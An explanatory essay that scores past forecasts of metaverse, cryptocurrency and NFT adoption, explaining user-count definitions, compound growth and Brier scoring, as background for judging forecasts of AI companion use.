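# What Failed Metaverse and Crypto Forecasts Teach About Predicting AI Companion Use

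## How adoption forecasts are stated and scored

An adoption forecast states how many people, or what share of a population, will use a technology by a given date. Research firms sell these forecasts to businesses, banks offer them to investors, and executives cite them to justify spending. Between 2015 and 2023, all three groups and panels of experts published forecasts for virtual worlds, cryptocurrency and NFTs. Many of the dates have passed, so readers can compare those forecasts with the outcomes. Similar forecasts now exist for AI companions, but most of their dates are in the future. A fair comparison requires defined terms and some arithmetic, because the same forecast can look badly wrong against one count of users and nearly right against another.

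### The technologies

A metaverse is a shared, persistent virtual world, usually three-dimensional, where people meet as avatars. The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word in 1992. Businesses became briefly interested in Second Life, which Linden Lab opened in 2003, during 2006 and 2007, but expectations rose much higher in October 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta. In Meta's *Founder’s Letter, 2021* (2021), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg hoped that the metaverse would "reach a billion people" within a decade. He also conceded, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Mark Zuckerberg about the Metaverse*, that there was "a lot of ambiguity" about the word. Some forecasters took it to include ordinary online games and shopping. Quartz reported in March 2026 that Meta's own virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had never drawn more than a few hundred thousand monthly users, while the division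 behind it had lost nearly $80 billion since 2020. That month, Meta decided to drop Horizon Worlds from its headsets, partly reversed the decision within days, and is now moving most of the worlds into an app for mobile games, according to Luna's *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (2026).

Cryptocurrency is digital money, such as bitcoin, that people transfer over a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without a central bank. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a blockchain record of ownership of a particular digital item, often a picture. The buyer owns only the record, and anyone can still copy the picture. Bitcoin had a price boom in 2017 and a larger one in 2021. *‘NFT’ is Collins Dictionary’s word of the year* (Morris, 2021) notes that bitcoin hit new records in 2021 and that smaller coins such as Dogecoin surged. In March of that year,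 Christie's sold an NFT by the artist Beeple for £50.3 million. Collins, the dictionary publisher, tracks how often words appear in a large body of text. According to its announcement, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *NFT is the Collins Dictionary Word of of Year 2021* (2021), use of "NFT" rose 11,273% that year, "crypto" rose 468% and "metaverse" rose twelvefold. The percentage for "NFT" is presumably so large because the term was hardly used before.

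An AI companion is an AI system that people use for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship. Some people use companion apps built and sold for this purpose, such as Replika (launched in 2017) or Character.AI (open to the public since 2022), while others use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for chatbots designed to engage emotionally with users, and California's and New York's laws differ from each other, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, traces the first uptake to the isolation of the coronavirus pandemic. Commercial interest came later. Eight companion apps debuted in 2024 on the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's list of the top 100 generative-AI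 consumer apps, according to Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* (2024); the 2023 list had two. Cambridge Dictionary's word of the year for 2025 was "parasocial", which describes one-sided bonds with celebrities, fictional characters and now AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025).

### The parts of a checkable forecast

A forecast can give a number and a date and still be unclear. For example, two people could argue in 2031 about whether the invented forecast "A quarter of people will use virtual worlds by 2030" had come true. Real forecasts often look like this. Gartner (2022) was more specific than most when it forecast that 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026.

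"A quarter of people" does not specify a population. A quarter of the world is about two billion people, and a quarter of American adults is fewer than 70 million. "Use" could mean wearing a headset to meet friends as an avatar, or playing a game on a phone. The forecast gives no frequency, so a person who visited once in 2024 and never went back might count. "By 2030" could refer to the first day of the year or the last, and it is unclear whether the forecast would count as correct if use peaked in 2027 and then collapsed. The forecast also does not specify which data source would be used to measure the outcome.

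An improved version might read, "In a representative survey of American adults in December 2030, at least 25% will report having entered a three-dimensional virtual world, on any device, on at least one of the previous seven days." This is a forecast of adoption in the strict sense, meaning the share of a stated population that uses a technology at a stated frequency at a stated date. People could still disagree about whether a particular game is a virtual world, or about what happens if nobody runs the survey. Forecasting platforms therefore attach resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling a question.

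The choice of data source can matter as much as anything else in a forecast's wording. In October 2022 the data firm DappRadar put the daily users of Decentraland, a virtual world built on a blockchain, at 38. After a public dispute it revised the figure to 650, according to CoinDesk's *DappRadar Says Decentraland has 650 Daily Active Users* (2022). DappRadar counted digital wallets that made a blockchain transaction, so it missed visitors who bought nothing. Decentraland replied with its own count of 56,697 monthly users for September, according to PC Gamer's *This billion-dollar metaverse claims it has 7000 daily users, not 38*. CoinDesk objected that the company's numbers did not account for bots or idle visitors. Part of the gap comes from comparing daily with monthly users, but DappRadar's own 30-day figure was 7,490, so the two monthly counts still differ more than sevenfold.

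### Different counts of the same service

Second Life is the clearest example because a journalist pressed Linden Lab for several counts at almost the same moment. The figures below come from CNNMoney's *Why Second Life Numbers DO Matter* (2007) and the comments beneath it.

| What the number counts, about January 2007 | Second Life |
|---|---|
| Registered "residents" | over 2.3 million |
| People who had ever logged in | 1,525,670 |
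| People who had logged in more than 30 days after signing up | 252,284 |
| Paying members | over 40,000 |
| People online at any one time | 15,000–20,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and neither is false. The second row is less certain than its seven digits suggest, because Linden Lab told people apart by email address or payment details, and one commenter knew users with ten accounts under different fake addresses. By May the number of residents had passed six million, and the commissioner of the National Basketball Association was citing six million "users". BetaNews' *How Many Users Does Second Life Really Have?* (2007) put the number of regular users at roughly 320,000, based on the company's own retention rate of close to 10%. The measurement firm comScore announced 1.28 million "active users", meaning anyone who had logged in during March.

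Ever-use is the share of people who have used something at least once, so a service's ever-use figure stays the same even if all its users leave. Surveys of AI companions already show a gap between ever-use and regular use. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five British 18-to-24-year-olds had interacted with an AI companion, but only about half of those were regular users, or roughly 40% of the age group.

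Monthly active users are the accounts or people that used a service at least once in a month, and daily active users are those that used it on a given day. No fixed rate converts one into the other, because the ratio depends on how often each user returns. A service with 30 million monthly users averages one million daily users if each uses it on only one day of a 30-day month, and 30 million if all of them use it every day.

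Revenue depends on how many people pay and how much. The Beeple sale added £50.3 million to the year's NFT sales but only one transaction to the count. An asset's price is an even less direct measure of use, because it reflects what buyers will pay for a share of a fixed or slowly growing stock, often in the hope of reselling it. The price can rise tenfold without any new owners if existing owners bid more. CoinDesk described Decentraland as a $1.1 billion platform in the same report that put its daily wallets at 650, when its token had already lost 80% of its price since the start of the year. A forecaster could have predicted bitcoin's price correctly for a decade and learned very little about how many people would use it for everyday purchases.

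### Compound growth

Many market forecasts start from a base-year estimate, the present size of the market, and apply a constant rate of growth to it. The growth compounds: each period's increase is a percentage of a total that already includes the earlier increases. The writer Clay Shirky, who had criticised the press for repeating Linden Lab's totals, did the sum in his comments on the CNNMoney piece. Second Life had 2.3 million residents and had grown 77% in about two months. A year holds six such periods, so the same pace would give

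2.3 million × 1.77⁶ ≈ 71 million

residents by the end of 2007. Shirky, who rounded this to 70 million, then repeated the sum with the 252,284 people who had come back after 30 days and a monthly growth rate of 23%, and got 3 million. Even that was generous. The 23% compared one month's intake of returning users with the previous month's, and Shirky applied it to the whole accumulated total.

Market reports usually quote a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would carry a quantity from its starting value to its final one:

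(final value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

An error in the base-year estimate changes the forecast by the same proportion, so doubling the base doubles the forecast if the growth rate stays the same. An error in the growth rate compounds each year. Over ten years, a market grows about 14-fold at 30% a year and about 29-fold at 40%.

### Scoring a quantity

The simplest way to score a forecast of an amount is to divide it by the outcome, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. Meta's initial goal for Horizon Worlds was 500,000 monthly users, but the platform had fewer than 200,000, according to internal documents the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2022. The ratio is above 2.5, though a goal is not quite a forecast. The 77% growth that Shirky mocked implies 7.2 million residents at the start of May 2007. The website showed 6.16 million a week into the month, so the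 ratio is about 1.2.

The ratio of forecast to outcome lets us compare errors between a market of thousands and one of billions, which plain differences do not. If one forecast is double the outcome and another is half the outcome, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The ordinary average of these is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts lean optimistic, whereas the geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1. A forecast that 80% of a population will adopt a product can be too high by any factor, but it can't be much too low because the outcome can't exceed 100%. The ratio is meaningful only if the forecast and the outcome count the same thing.

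### Scoring a probability

Other forecasts attach a probability to an event, such as a 90% chance that a service will have 100 million monthly users by a certain date. A single outcome can rarely prove such a forecast wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Calibration can be checked over many forecasts, though. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

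The usual score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), then averaging over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. The figures here use the version now common for yes-or-no questions, which is half the original and runs from 0 to 1.

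Suppose Ann gives the service a 90% chance of reaching 100 million users, Ben gives it 20%, and it falls short. Ann scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the service had reached 100 million, Ann would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.64. One question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better. If Ann answered 90% and Ben 20% on ten such questions, and two of the ten events happened, Ann would average 0.65 and Ben 0.16. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is much better than Ann's average.

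Because the score squares the error, forecasters can't expect to gain by shading a forecast up or down. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. Brier wanted this property because he had seen forecasters hedge to suit whatever scoring system was in force. He also compared stated probabilities with results for 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time; when it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts were informative, but badly overconfident at the top of the scale.

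A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without any skill at telling one day from another. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. The actual forecasts did better, scoring about 0.10. The constant 30% is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases, and it is the natural benchmark to beat. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate it beforehand from earlier records.

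A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is. Meteorologists have decades of daily records and rarely disagree about what counts as a case. For a new virtual world, the reference class could be earlier virtual worlds such as Second Life, all online multiplayer games, or every new product from a company that already has billions of users. The base rate of reaching 100 million people is different in each class.

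## Market-research forecasts of the metaverse

### An hour a day by 2026

The best-known forecast of metaverse use came from the research firm Gartner in February 2022, just over three months after Facebook renamed itself Meta. Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse "for work, shopping, education, social and/or entertainment", and that 30% of the world's organisations would have products and services ready for it. It is now December 2026, so only a few weeks remain even if "by 2026" means by the end of the year.

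Gartner also published a definition, which makes its forecast easier to score than most. It defines the metaverse as a persistent shared space that works on any device from a tablet to a headset, belongs to no single vendor, and has an economy that runs on digital currencies and NFTs. Marty Resnick, a research vice president at the firm, noted that people were already attending virtual classrooms and buying digital land in separate environments, and expected a single environment to take over these activities eventually. Nothing like that exists, so the share of people who spend an hour a day in the metaverse is about zero by Gartner's definition.

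A more generous reading of Gartner's forecast counts any three-dimensional world where people meet as avatars. Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, had an average of 151.5 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to its owner. They spent 39.6 billion hours there that quarter, or about 2.8 hours per user per day, so many of them presumably spend at least an hour a day on it. Fortnite, a shooting game that also hosts concerts and player-made worlds, had 44.7 million players on its record day in November 2023, according to its developer, Epic Games. Even if nobody plays both, every account is a separate person and everyone stays for an hour, the total is 196 million people, or 2.4% of the world's population, and the forecast is still about ten times too high. Minecraft and smaller worlds would add to the total, but not the 1.8 billion people needed to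 reach the forecast.

Gartner's forecast comes true if ordinary online work, shopping and social media count as the metaverse, but by that definition it was already true when Gartner published it. Anyone who widens a definition to defend a forecast should apply the same definition to the starting date.

Counting games does change the conclusion about the broader trend. Roblox had about 54 million daily users in early 2022, so its audience nearly tripled in three and a half years. A forecast of strong growth for cheap, game-like worlds on phones and computers would have been fairly accurate. But Roblox opened in 2006, and it grew without the single shared environment, headsets or NFTs that made the metaverse sound new.

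The forecast about organisations is harder to score, because nobody counts how many have products that are "ready for metaverse". Most of the world's organisations are small shops, farms, schools and clinics, and it seems unlikely that nearly a third of them have such a product in any useful sense. To its credit, Gartner also warned companies against investing heavily in any one metaverse, because it was too early to know which investments would last.

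### Market values

Banks and consultancies mostly forecast dollar values rather than numbers of users. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-data company Bloomberg, expected the metaverse market to grow 13.1% a year, from $478.7 billion in 2020 to $783.3 billion in 2024, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security news site. The analysts reached the 2020 figure by counting a lot of existing technology as part of the metaverse, as NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, pointed out. Few businesses thought they were selling a metaverse that year. Some of the analysts' data came from Newzoo, which measures the video-games market.

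Counting this way protects a forecaster from large errors. About 61% of the money that Bloomberg Intelligence forecast for 2024 was already being spent in 2020, so if the market had not grown at all, the forecast would have been only 1.6 times too high. The forecast looks much worse against a narrower count. S&P Global's *Metaverse revenue forecast through 2028* (2024) put worldwide revenue at $17.5 billion in 2023 and projected growth of 25.5% a year, to $54.5 billion in 2028. That implies about $22 billion in 2024, and Bloomberg Intelligence's number is 36 times as large. The two firms were plainly counting different things, so neither ratio settles how accurate the forecast was. But an investor could have learned very little about whether people would take up something new from a total made up mostly of things they already bought.

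Citi's *Metaverse and Money* (2022) gives the largest forecasts, with a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030 and around five billion users. The top of the market range is about an eighth of the world's economic output in 2022. Citi explained that it used a "broad definition", which covered personal computers, game consoles and smartphones, and that it thought the metaverse might become the next version of the internet. Roughly five billion people were already online when Citi published the report. The user forecast depends on the internet turning into the metaverse, which would make nearly all of those people users by default.

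Citi hedged in other ways that people rarely quote. It described the trillions as a "total addressable market", which normally means the revenue available if sellers reached every possible customer. Actual sales could fall far short without contradicting the forecast. Citi also thought that streaming such a world would probably require computing to become more than 1,000 times as efficient.

In June 2022, *Value Creation in the Metaverse*, a report by the management consultancy McKinsey, estimated that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value by 2030. About half of this, $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion, would come from online shopping, which people could already do well on ordinary websites. Gaming, the activity that already drew people to virtual worlds, would account for at most $125 billion, or about a fortieth of the total.

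The estimates soon shrank. Bain's *Taking the Hyperbole Out of the Metaverse* (2023) projected $700 billion to $900 billion by 2030. While Apple's headset was still a rumour, Bloomberg Intelligence issued a new forecast of $615 billion by 2030, according to Tech Monitor. That was less than it had originally forecast for 2024. If the market in its first forecast had kept growing at 13.1% a year, it would have reached $1.6 trillion in 2030. The analysts had either become much less optimistic or changed what they were counting, and readers could not tell which from the two headline numbers.

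### Headsets

The research firm IDC greatly overestimated headset shipments, which ought to be easier to forecast than "the metaverse" because manufacturers know how many headsets they ship. In March 2017 it expected shipments of virtual- and augmented-reality headsets to reach 99.4 million in 2021. Its own count for that year was 11.2 million, so the forecast was almost nine times the actual figure. The two figures don't cover quite the same products, because the forecast included cheap shells that held a phone in front of the eyes, and those had nearly disappeared by 2021. But failing to foresee their disappearance was part of IDC's error.

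IDC made its next long-range forecast in March 2022, after headset shipments had grown 92% in 2021. It expected shipments to grow another 47% in 2022 and to exceed 50 million a year by 2026. Instead, they fell by about a fifth in 2022, to 8.8 million.

IDC expected shipments of virtual- and mixed-reality headsets to fall by more than 40% in 2025, while the combined market for headsets and smart glasses grew by nearly 40%. Headset shipments were already below ten million, so a fall of that size puts 50 million in 2026 out of reach. The glasses are mostly a different kind of product. The popular Ray-Ban Meta model has a camera, speakers and an AI assistant, but its standard version has no display, so its wearer can't enter a virtual world. Whitfield (2026), in *Horizon Worlds Leaves VR for Good on Sunday*, calls the glasses Meta's one real commercial success in this area. A forecaster who counts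 them together with headsets can report a growing "AR/VR" market in a year when the headsets that the metaverse was supposed to need were selling badly.

### Meta's targets and losses

Unlike research firms, Meta could spend money to make its forecast come true, but it still missed its 2022 user goal for Horizon Worlds, which was also the subject of a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Well into the year, the company cut the goal from 500,000 monthly users to 280,000, and even the lower goal was at least 1.4 times the actual number.

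Mark Zuckerberg's hope of a billion people within a decade applied to the metaverse as a whole and runs until 2031. For Horizon Worlds alone to reach a billion from a few hundred thousand monthly users, say 300,000, it would need to grow fivefold every year for five years. *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that its mobile app had reached 45 million downloads by March 2026. Only 1.5 million of these came in the first eleven weeks of 2026, and downloads show at best how many people have ever used the app. Even if everyone who had ever downloaded it used it each month, the total would still have to grow 22-fold to reach a billion.

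Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets, glasses and virtual worlds, has lost more money each year since 2019. The figures below come from Meta's published results for 2019 to 2021, Meta (2024) for 2022 and 2023, and Meta (2026) for the last two years.

| Year | Reality Labs operating loss |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 billion |
| 2020 | $6.6 billion |
| 2021 | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion |
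| 2023 | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion |

The division lost $83.6 billion from 2020 to 2025. In 2025 it lost almost nine dollars for every dollar of revenue, and its revenue in the last quarter, which includes Christmas shopping, was 12% lower than a year earlier. Meta now expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's third-quarter results. The total since 2020 should therefore pass $100 billion by the end of 2026.

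These losses are weak evidence about adoption, because they reflect what Meta chose to spend on glasses and long-term research as well as on virtual worlds, and a company can lose money on a product that people like. They are better evidence of how long an organisation will stand by a forecast after the expected users fail to appear. In his statement with the annual results in February 2024, Zuckerberg still mentioned "AI and the metaverse". In January 2026 he looked forward to "personal superintelligence" and did not mention the metaverse.

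On March 17, 2026, Meta told users that Horizon Worlds would stop working on its Quest headsets after June 15. Some of the company's own worlds, including Horizon Central, were due to close to headset owners by the end of March, according to Engadget's *Meta will shut down VR Horizon Worlds access in June*. Fans protested, and within about a day chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth announced that the headset version would stay "for the foreseeable future". The reprieve covered only existing games, and users should not expect new ones, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't shutting down its VR metaverse after all*. Whitfield reported in June that creators were about to lose the ability to build or update worlds from inside a headset. Bosworth explained the move away from headsets by saying that phones offered a "much bigger audience", which was also true in 2021.

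### The growth that 2030 would require

The larger market forecasts for 2030 can't be compared with the outcome yet, but they can be tested now by calculating how fast the market would have to grow from here to reach them. Some predictions look even further ahead, such as those in a 2022 canvass by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, which asked experts about the metaverse in 2040.

The answer depends on the size of the market in 2026. It is about $35 billion on S&P Global's path and about $1 trillion on Bloomberg Intelligence's original path, which includes existing games and much else. Both figures are projections, so the rates below are rough.

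| Forecast for 2030 | Yearly growth needed from $35 billion | Yearly growth needed from $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Citi, $8–13 trillion | 290–340% | 68–90% |
| McKinsey, up to $5 trillion | 247% | 49% |
| Bain, $700–900 billion | 112–126% | none |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's later forecast, $615 billion | 105% | none |

On the narrow count, the market would have to double every year for four years to meet the most cautious forecast in the table, and roughly quadruple each year to meet Citi's. S&P Global expects it to grow by about a quarter each year. On the broad count, existing industries already exceed Bain's range and Bloomberg Intelligence's later figure, so neither forecast requires any growth. Citi's still looks unlikely, because it requires growth of at least 68% a year, and Bloomberg Intelligence expected 13% a year at the height of the enthusiasm.

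The larger forecasts could still come true, since markets sometimes accelerate. But something would have to cause the acceleration, and Meta, which has spent more than anyone trying to find that cause, plans to spend less next year. Reality Labs' revenue grew by 3% in 2025. It would be reasonable to treat the Citi and McKinsey forecasts as already failed, while allowing a small chance that they come true, and to leave Bain's unscored until someone specifies which sales count.

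### The sceptics' reasons

In March 2022, while the boom was still going on, Gartner's competitor Forrester concluded that the metaverse did not yet exist and was "years from actualization". Its main reason, as NAB Amplify summarised it, was that users could not move between virtual worlds as easily as they click from one website to the next. That would require common standards for carrying a person's identity and possessions between worlds. In a Forrester survey, just 28% of British adults were excited about a three-dimensional internet. David Truog, one of the analysts who worked on the report, still thought that the metaverse was coming and that companies should start experimenting.

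Forrester was right about the timing, and virtual worlds are still unconnected. It's much less clear that that's why people stayed away. Roblox nearly tripled its audience without letting users take their avatars into Fortnite, so a closed world can evidently do very well. The survey was probably the better clue to later use. Excitement about an idea doesn't predict use well, but the survey was at least about what people wanted, while most forecasts of the time focused on what companies planned to build.

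Citi's *Life the Metaverse and Everything* also reported a more basic objection from some industry experts, who thought the metaverse was more hype than substance and added little for users beyond existing internet applications. Of the objections in the report, this one has held up best. The report also lists shortages of computing power, hardware and bandwidth as obstacles, along with privacy and regulation. These were real obstacles to the seamless world Citi imagined, but they can't explain why people ignored the virtual worlds that already existed, since Roblox works on an ordinary phone.

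Some metaverse sceptics conceded too much. The technology journalist Eliot Beer, despite earlier doubts, thought businesses had a clear use for virtual spaces after attending a press conference in one as an avatar. The IT company DXC, which hosted the event, argued that colleagues could bump into each other in such spaces, which doesn't happen in scheduled video calls. Meta built Horizon Workrooms, an app for meetings in virtual reality, for the same customers, but closed it as a separate product in February 2026.

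### Gartner on search engines

Gartner's record on the metaverse could reflect bad luck with one topic, so it helps to check the firm's forecast about a technology that did spread. In February 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25% by 2026 as AI chatbots and other virtual agents took over queries. The forecast gives the size and date of the drop but no data source or starting year. The natural reading is a drop from the 2023 level.

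The available evidence suggests that search volume did not fall by 25%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in February 2026 that Google Search had more usage in the last quarter of 2025 than ever before. Google handles about nine in ten searches worldwide. If its volume has not fallen, total volume cannot have fallen by 25%, even if every other search engine had closed. Pichai has an obvious interest in saying this, and Apple executive Eddy Cue gave contrary testimony in May 2025, when he told a court that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time. But a decline in one browser does not show that searches worldwide fell by a quarter, and Google responded that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

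Visits to chatbots grew 80.9% in a year but still made up only about 3% of the combined traffic of chatbots and search engines, according to OneLittleWeb data cited by AI CERTs, a training company. If each visit had replaced one search, search engines would have lost about 3% of their traffic. The share of queries may be higher because a visit can contain many questions, and chatbot use has kept growing since. Even so, 3% is far below 25%.

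Gartner wrote of search engines losing market share to chatbots, and a person who reads an AI-written summary on Google is still using a search engine. The forecast can be defended only through its word "traditional". Google began placing these summaries above its results for American users in May 2024, and a search that returns one is arguably no longer traditional. On that reading, the forecast might even be too low. Gartner's advice to marketers has proved more accurate than its number. The firm warned them that AI would force them to rethink how they reached customers, and the Pew Research Center found that American users who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, against 15% for those who saw none.

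Within weeks, critics doubted Gartner's forecast of a 25% drop. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* observed that Microsoft's Bing had hardly gained any share of search in 2023 despite its new chatbot. Search Engine Journal argued that cost more or less ruled out chatbots replacing search, since an AI answer cost about ten times as much as a search and a chatbot subscription cost $20 a month. But companies soon gave capable chatbots away, and Google paid for AI answers itself. Search Engine Journal's better argument was that Gartner had assumed search engines would stay the same while chatbots improved. Google added the new technology to the search engine people already used, and they kept searching there while also taking up chatbots.

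## Forecasts of cryptocurrency and NFT use

Cryptocurrency is easier to define than the metaverse, but forecasters often fail to distinguish between its ownership, its use in payments and its price. Someone can own bitcoin without ever spending it, and the price can rise without any increase in owners or payments.

### One billion owners by the end of 2022

In January 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com estimated in its *Crypto Market Sizing Report 2021 and 2022 Forecast* that the number of cryptocurrency owners worldwide had risen from 106 million to 295 million during 2021, and predicted that it would reach one billion by the end of 2022. The company's next annual count, in *Crypto Market Sizing Report 2022*, was 425 million, so the forecast was 2.4 times the company's own count.

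Crypto.com forecast a billion owners by assuming that the number would keep growing at about its 2021 rate. But the number grew 178% that year, and another 178% would have produced only 820 million. Growth had also slowed. The crypto news site Forkast reported 221 million owners in June 2021, double the January figure, but the number grew by only a third in the second half of the year. Two more half-years at the slower pace would have given about 526 million, 1.2 times the later count.

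The number of cryptocurrency owners worldwide reached 580 million in December 2023, according to The Block's *Global crypto owners increased 34% to 580 million by end of 2023*, and 741 million in December 2025. It grew 12.4% in 2025. At that rate it would pass a billion in mid-2028, five and a half years later than forecast.

Crypto.com has to estimate these numbers because a blockchain records addresses, not people. One person can have many addresses, and an exchange can hold the coins of millions of customers in a few. For the 2021 count, the company's analysts found 28.4 million bitcoin addresses linked to 24 exchanges and made a small correction for people who used more than one. They then divided by 17.5%, their estimate of the share of users who move bitcoin from one exchange to another (presumably the ones who leave a visible trace), and by 92%, the exchanges' share of the market:

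28.4 million ÷ (0.175 × 0.92) ≈ 176 million bitcoin owners

A similar calculation gave 23 million owners of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Further adjustments, mainly to include people who own only other cryptocurrencies, raised the total to 295 million people, nearly nine times the number of addresses the analysts had started with (about 34 million).

The result depends heavily on the 17.5%, which came at least partly from Crypto.com's own customers. If the true share were 35%, the estimate of bitcoin owners would halve. For December 2025, the company used 12.7% instead. The number of addresses had grown by half since 2021, to 42.6 million, but with the smaller divisor, the estimate of bitcoin owners doubled to about 364 million. With the old divisor, it would have been 265 million.

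Crypto.com also assumes that everyone it has detected still owns cryptocurrency, although it concedes that some may have sold. Its figure is therefore closer to the number of people who have ever owned cryptocurrency than to the number who own it now, and it can hardly fall even if many owners sell.

### What household surveys found

A survey that asks a new sample the same questions each year can show when people stop using a technology. The Federal Reserve has asked about cryptocurrency in its annual household survey since 2021. The latest report, *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), distinguishes people who "bought cryptocurrency or held as an investment" in the previous year from those who used it to buy something or make a payment, and from those who sent it to friends or family.

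| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who bought or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| US adults who bought something or made a payment with it | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| US adults who sent it to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| US adults with any of these uses | 12% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Crypto.com's count of owners worldwide, December | 295 million | 425 million | 580 million | 659 million | 741 million |

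Bitcoin lost almost two-thirds of its price in 2022. The share of American adults who held cryptocurrency fell from 11% to 8%, while Crypto.com's worldwide count of owners rose by 130 million. People elsewhere may have bought while Americans sold, but the count would also have risen if its method never removed people who sold. By December 2025 the count equaled about one in eight adults worldwide, a higher rate of ownership than the Federal Reserve found in the United States. Ownership could be higher elsewhere, since people whose national currency is losing value have more reason to hold an alternative. However, the count is weak evidence of this because it depends on a divisor drawn partly from one exchange's customers.

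Other American surveys give higher figures, often because they ask a different question. The Pew Research Center asks whether people have ever invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency, and 16% said yes in 2021 and 17% in early 2024. The Federal Reserve's figure for use in the past year fell by a third between 2021 and 2024, a drop that Pew's question could not have detected because it also counts people who have stopped. Gallup asked about current ownership in June 2025 and found 14%.

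The highest figure comes from another exchange, Gemini (unrelated to Google's chatbot). Its *2024 Global State of Crypto* reported that 21% of American respondents owned cryptocurrency, and described that share as steady through the 2022 crash. The Federal Reserve found that 8% of adults used cryptocurrency in any way in 2024. An exchange benefits from a high figure, but differences in the surveys' wording and recruitment might explain much of the gap. The Federal Reserve warns that its own figure may be too high, because its online respondents may be keener on technology than the average adult.

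Use of cryptocurrency for payments has stayed very low. In 2025, 2% of adults, or roughly five million people, used it for any kind of transaction. When asked for their main reason, 26% of these users said the person or business receiving the money preferred it, which was the most common answer. Another 19% wanted to send money faster, 17% wanted privacy and 14% found it cheaper. Only 7% chose it because they did not trust banks. Transaction use was higher among people without bank accounts, but still only 6%, although enthusiasts had long argued that cryptocurrency would help this group.

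PYMNTS's *Fed Report Shows Crypto Still Has an Everyday Use Problem* concludes that cryptocurrency works mainly as an investment and not as money. The evidence is strong for Americans because the pattern has held through a boom, a crash and another boom. It is weaker for countries with high inflation or limits on buying foreign currency, which the Fed's survey does not cover.

### NFT market values

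The investment bank Jefferies forecast in January 2022 that the NFT market would be worth over $35 billion that year and over $80 billion by 2025, according to CoinDesk's *Jefferies Sees the NFT Market Reaching More Than $80B in Value* (2022). These figures are market capitalisations, the combined value of all existing NFTs, so they cannot be compared directly with sales. *Bored Apes and CryptoPunks help jolt NFT market to over 21,000% growth* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) reported that the tracking site NonFungible.com had recorded $17.6 billion of sales in 2021, more than 200 times the 2020 total. Sales totals include every resale of the same NFT, and traders can inflate them by selling NFTs between their own wallets.

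Market capitalisation has different problems. Collective Shift, a crypto research service, listed two estimates from early 2022. NFTGo added up the last price of every NFT it tracked and got $12.5 billion, while DappRadar multiplied the lowest price in each collection by the number of items in it and got more than $8 billion. DappRadar's method values a collection of 10,000 pictures with a lowest price of $2,000 at $20 million, even if only five people want one. NFTGo's method counts a picture that sold for $1 million at the height of the boom as worth $1 million until it sells for less, so the total falls slowly when trading nearly stops.

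Jefferies therefore expected the market's value to roughly triple in a year by NFTGo's count, or quadruple by DappRadar's, and then more than double again. Instead, the market collapsed, and in late 2025 the data site CoinGecko valued the collections it tracks at under $3 billion, so the forecast for that year was more than 25 times too high.

MarketsandMarkets' *Non-Fungible Tokens Market* (2022) put the market at $3 billion in 2022 and expected it to grow 35% a year, reaching $13.6 billion by 2027. Jefferies' figures imply similar growth, about 32% a year from 2022 to 2025, but start from a 2022 market almost twelve times as large. Judging by the report's categories, MarketsandMarkets counted what companies earn from creating NFTs and running marketplaces, not what the NFTs themselves are worth.

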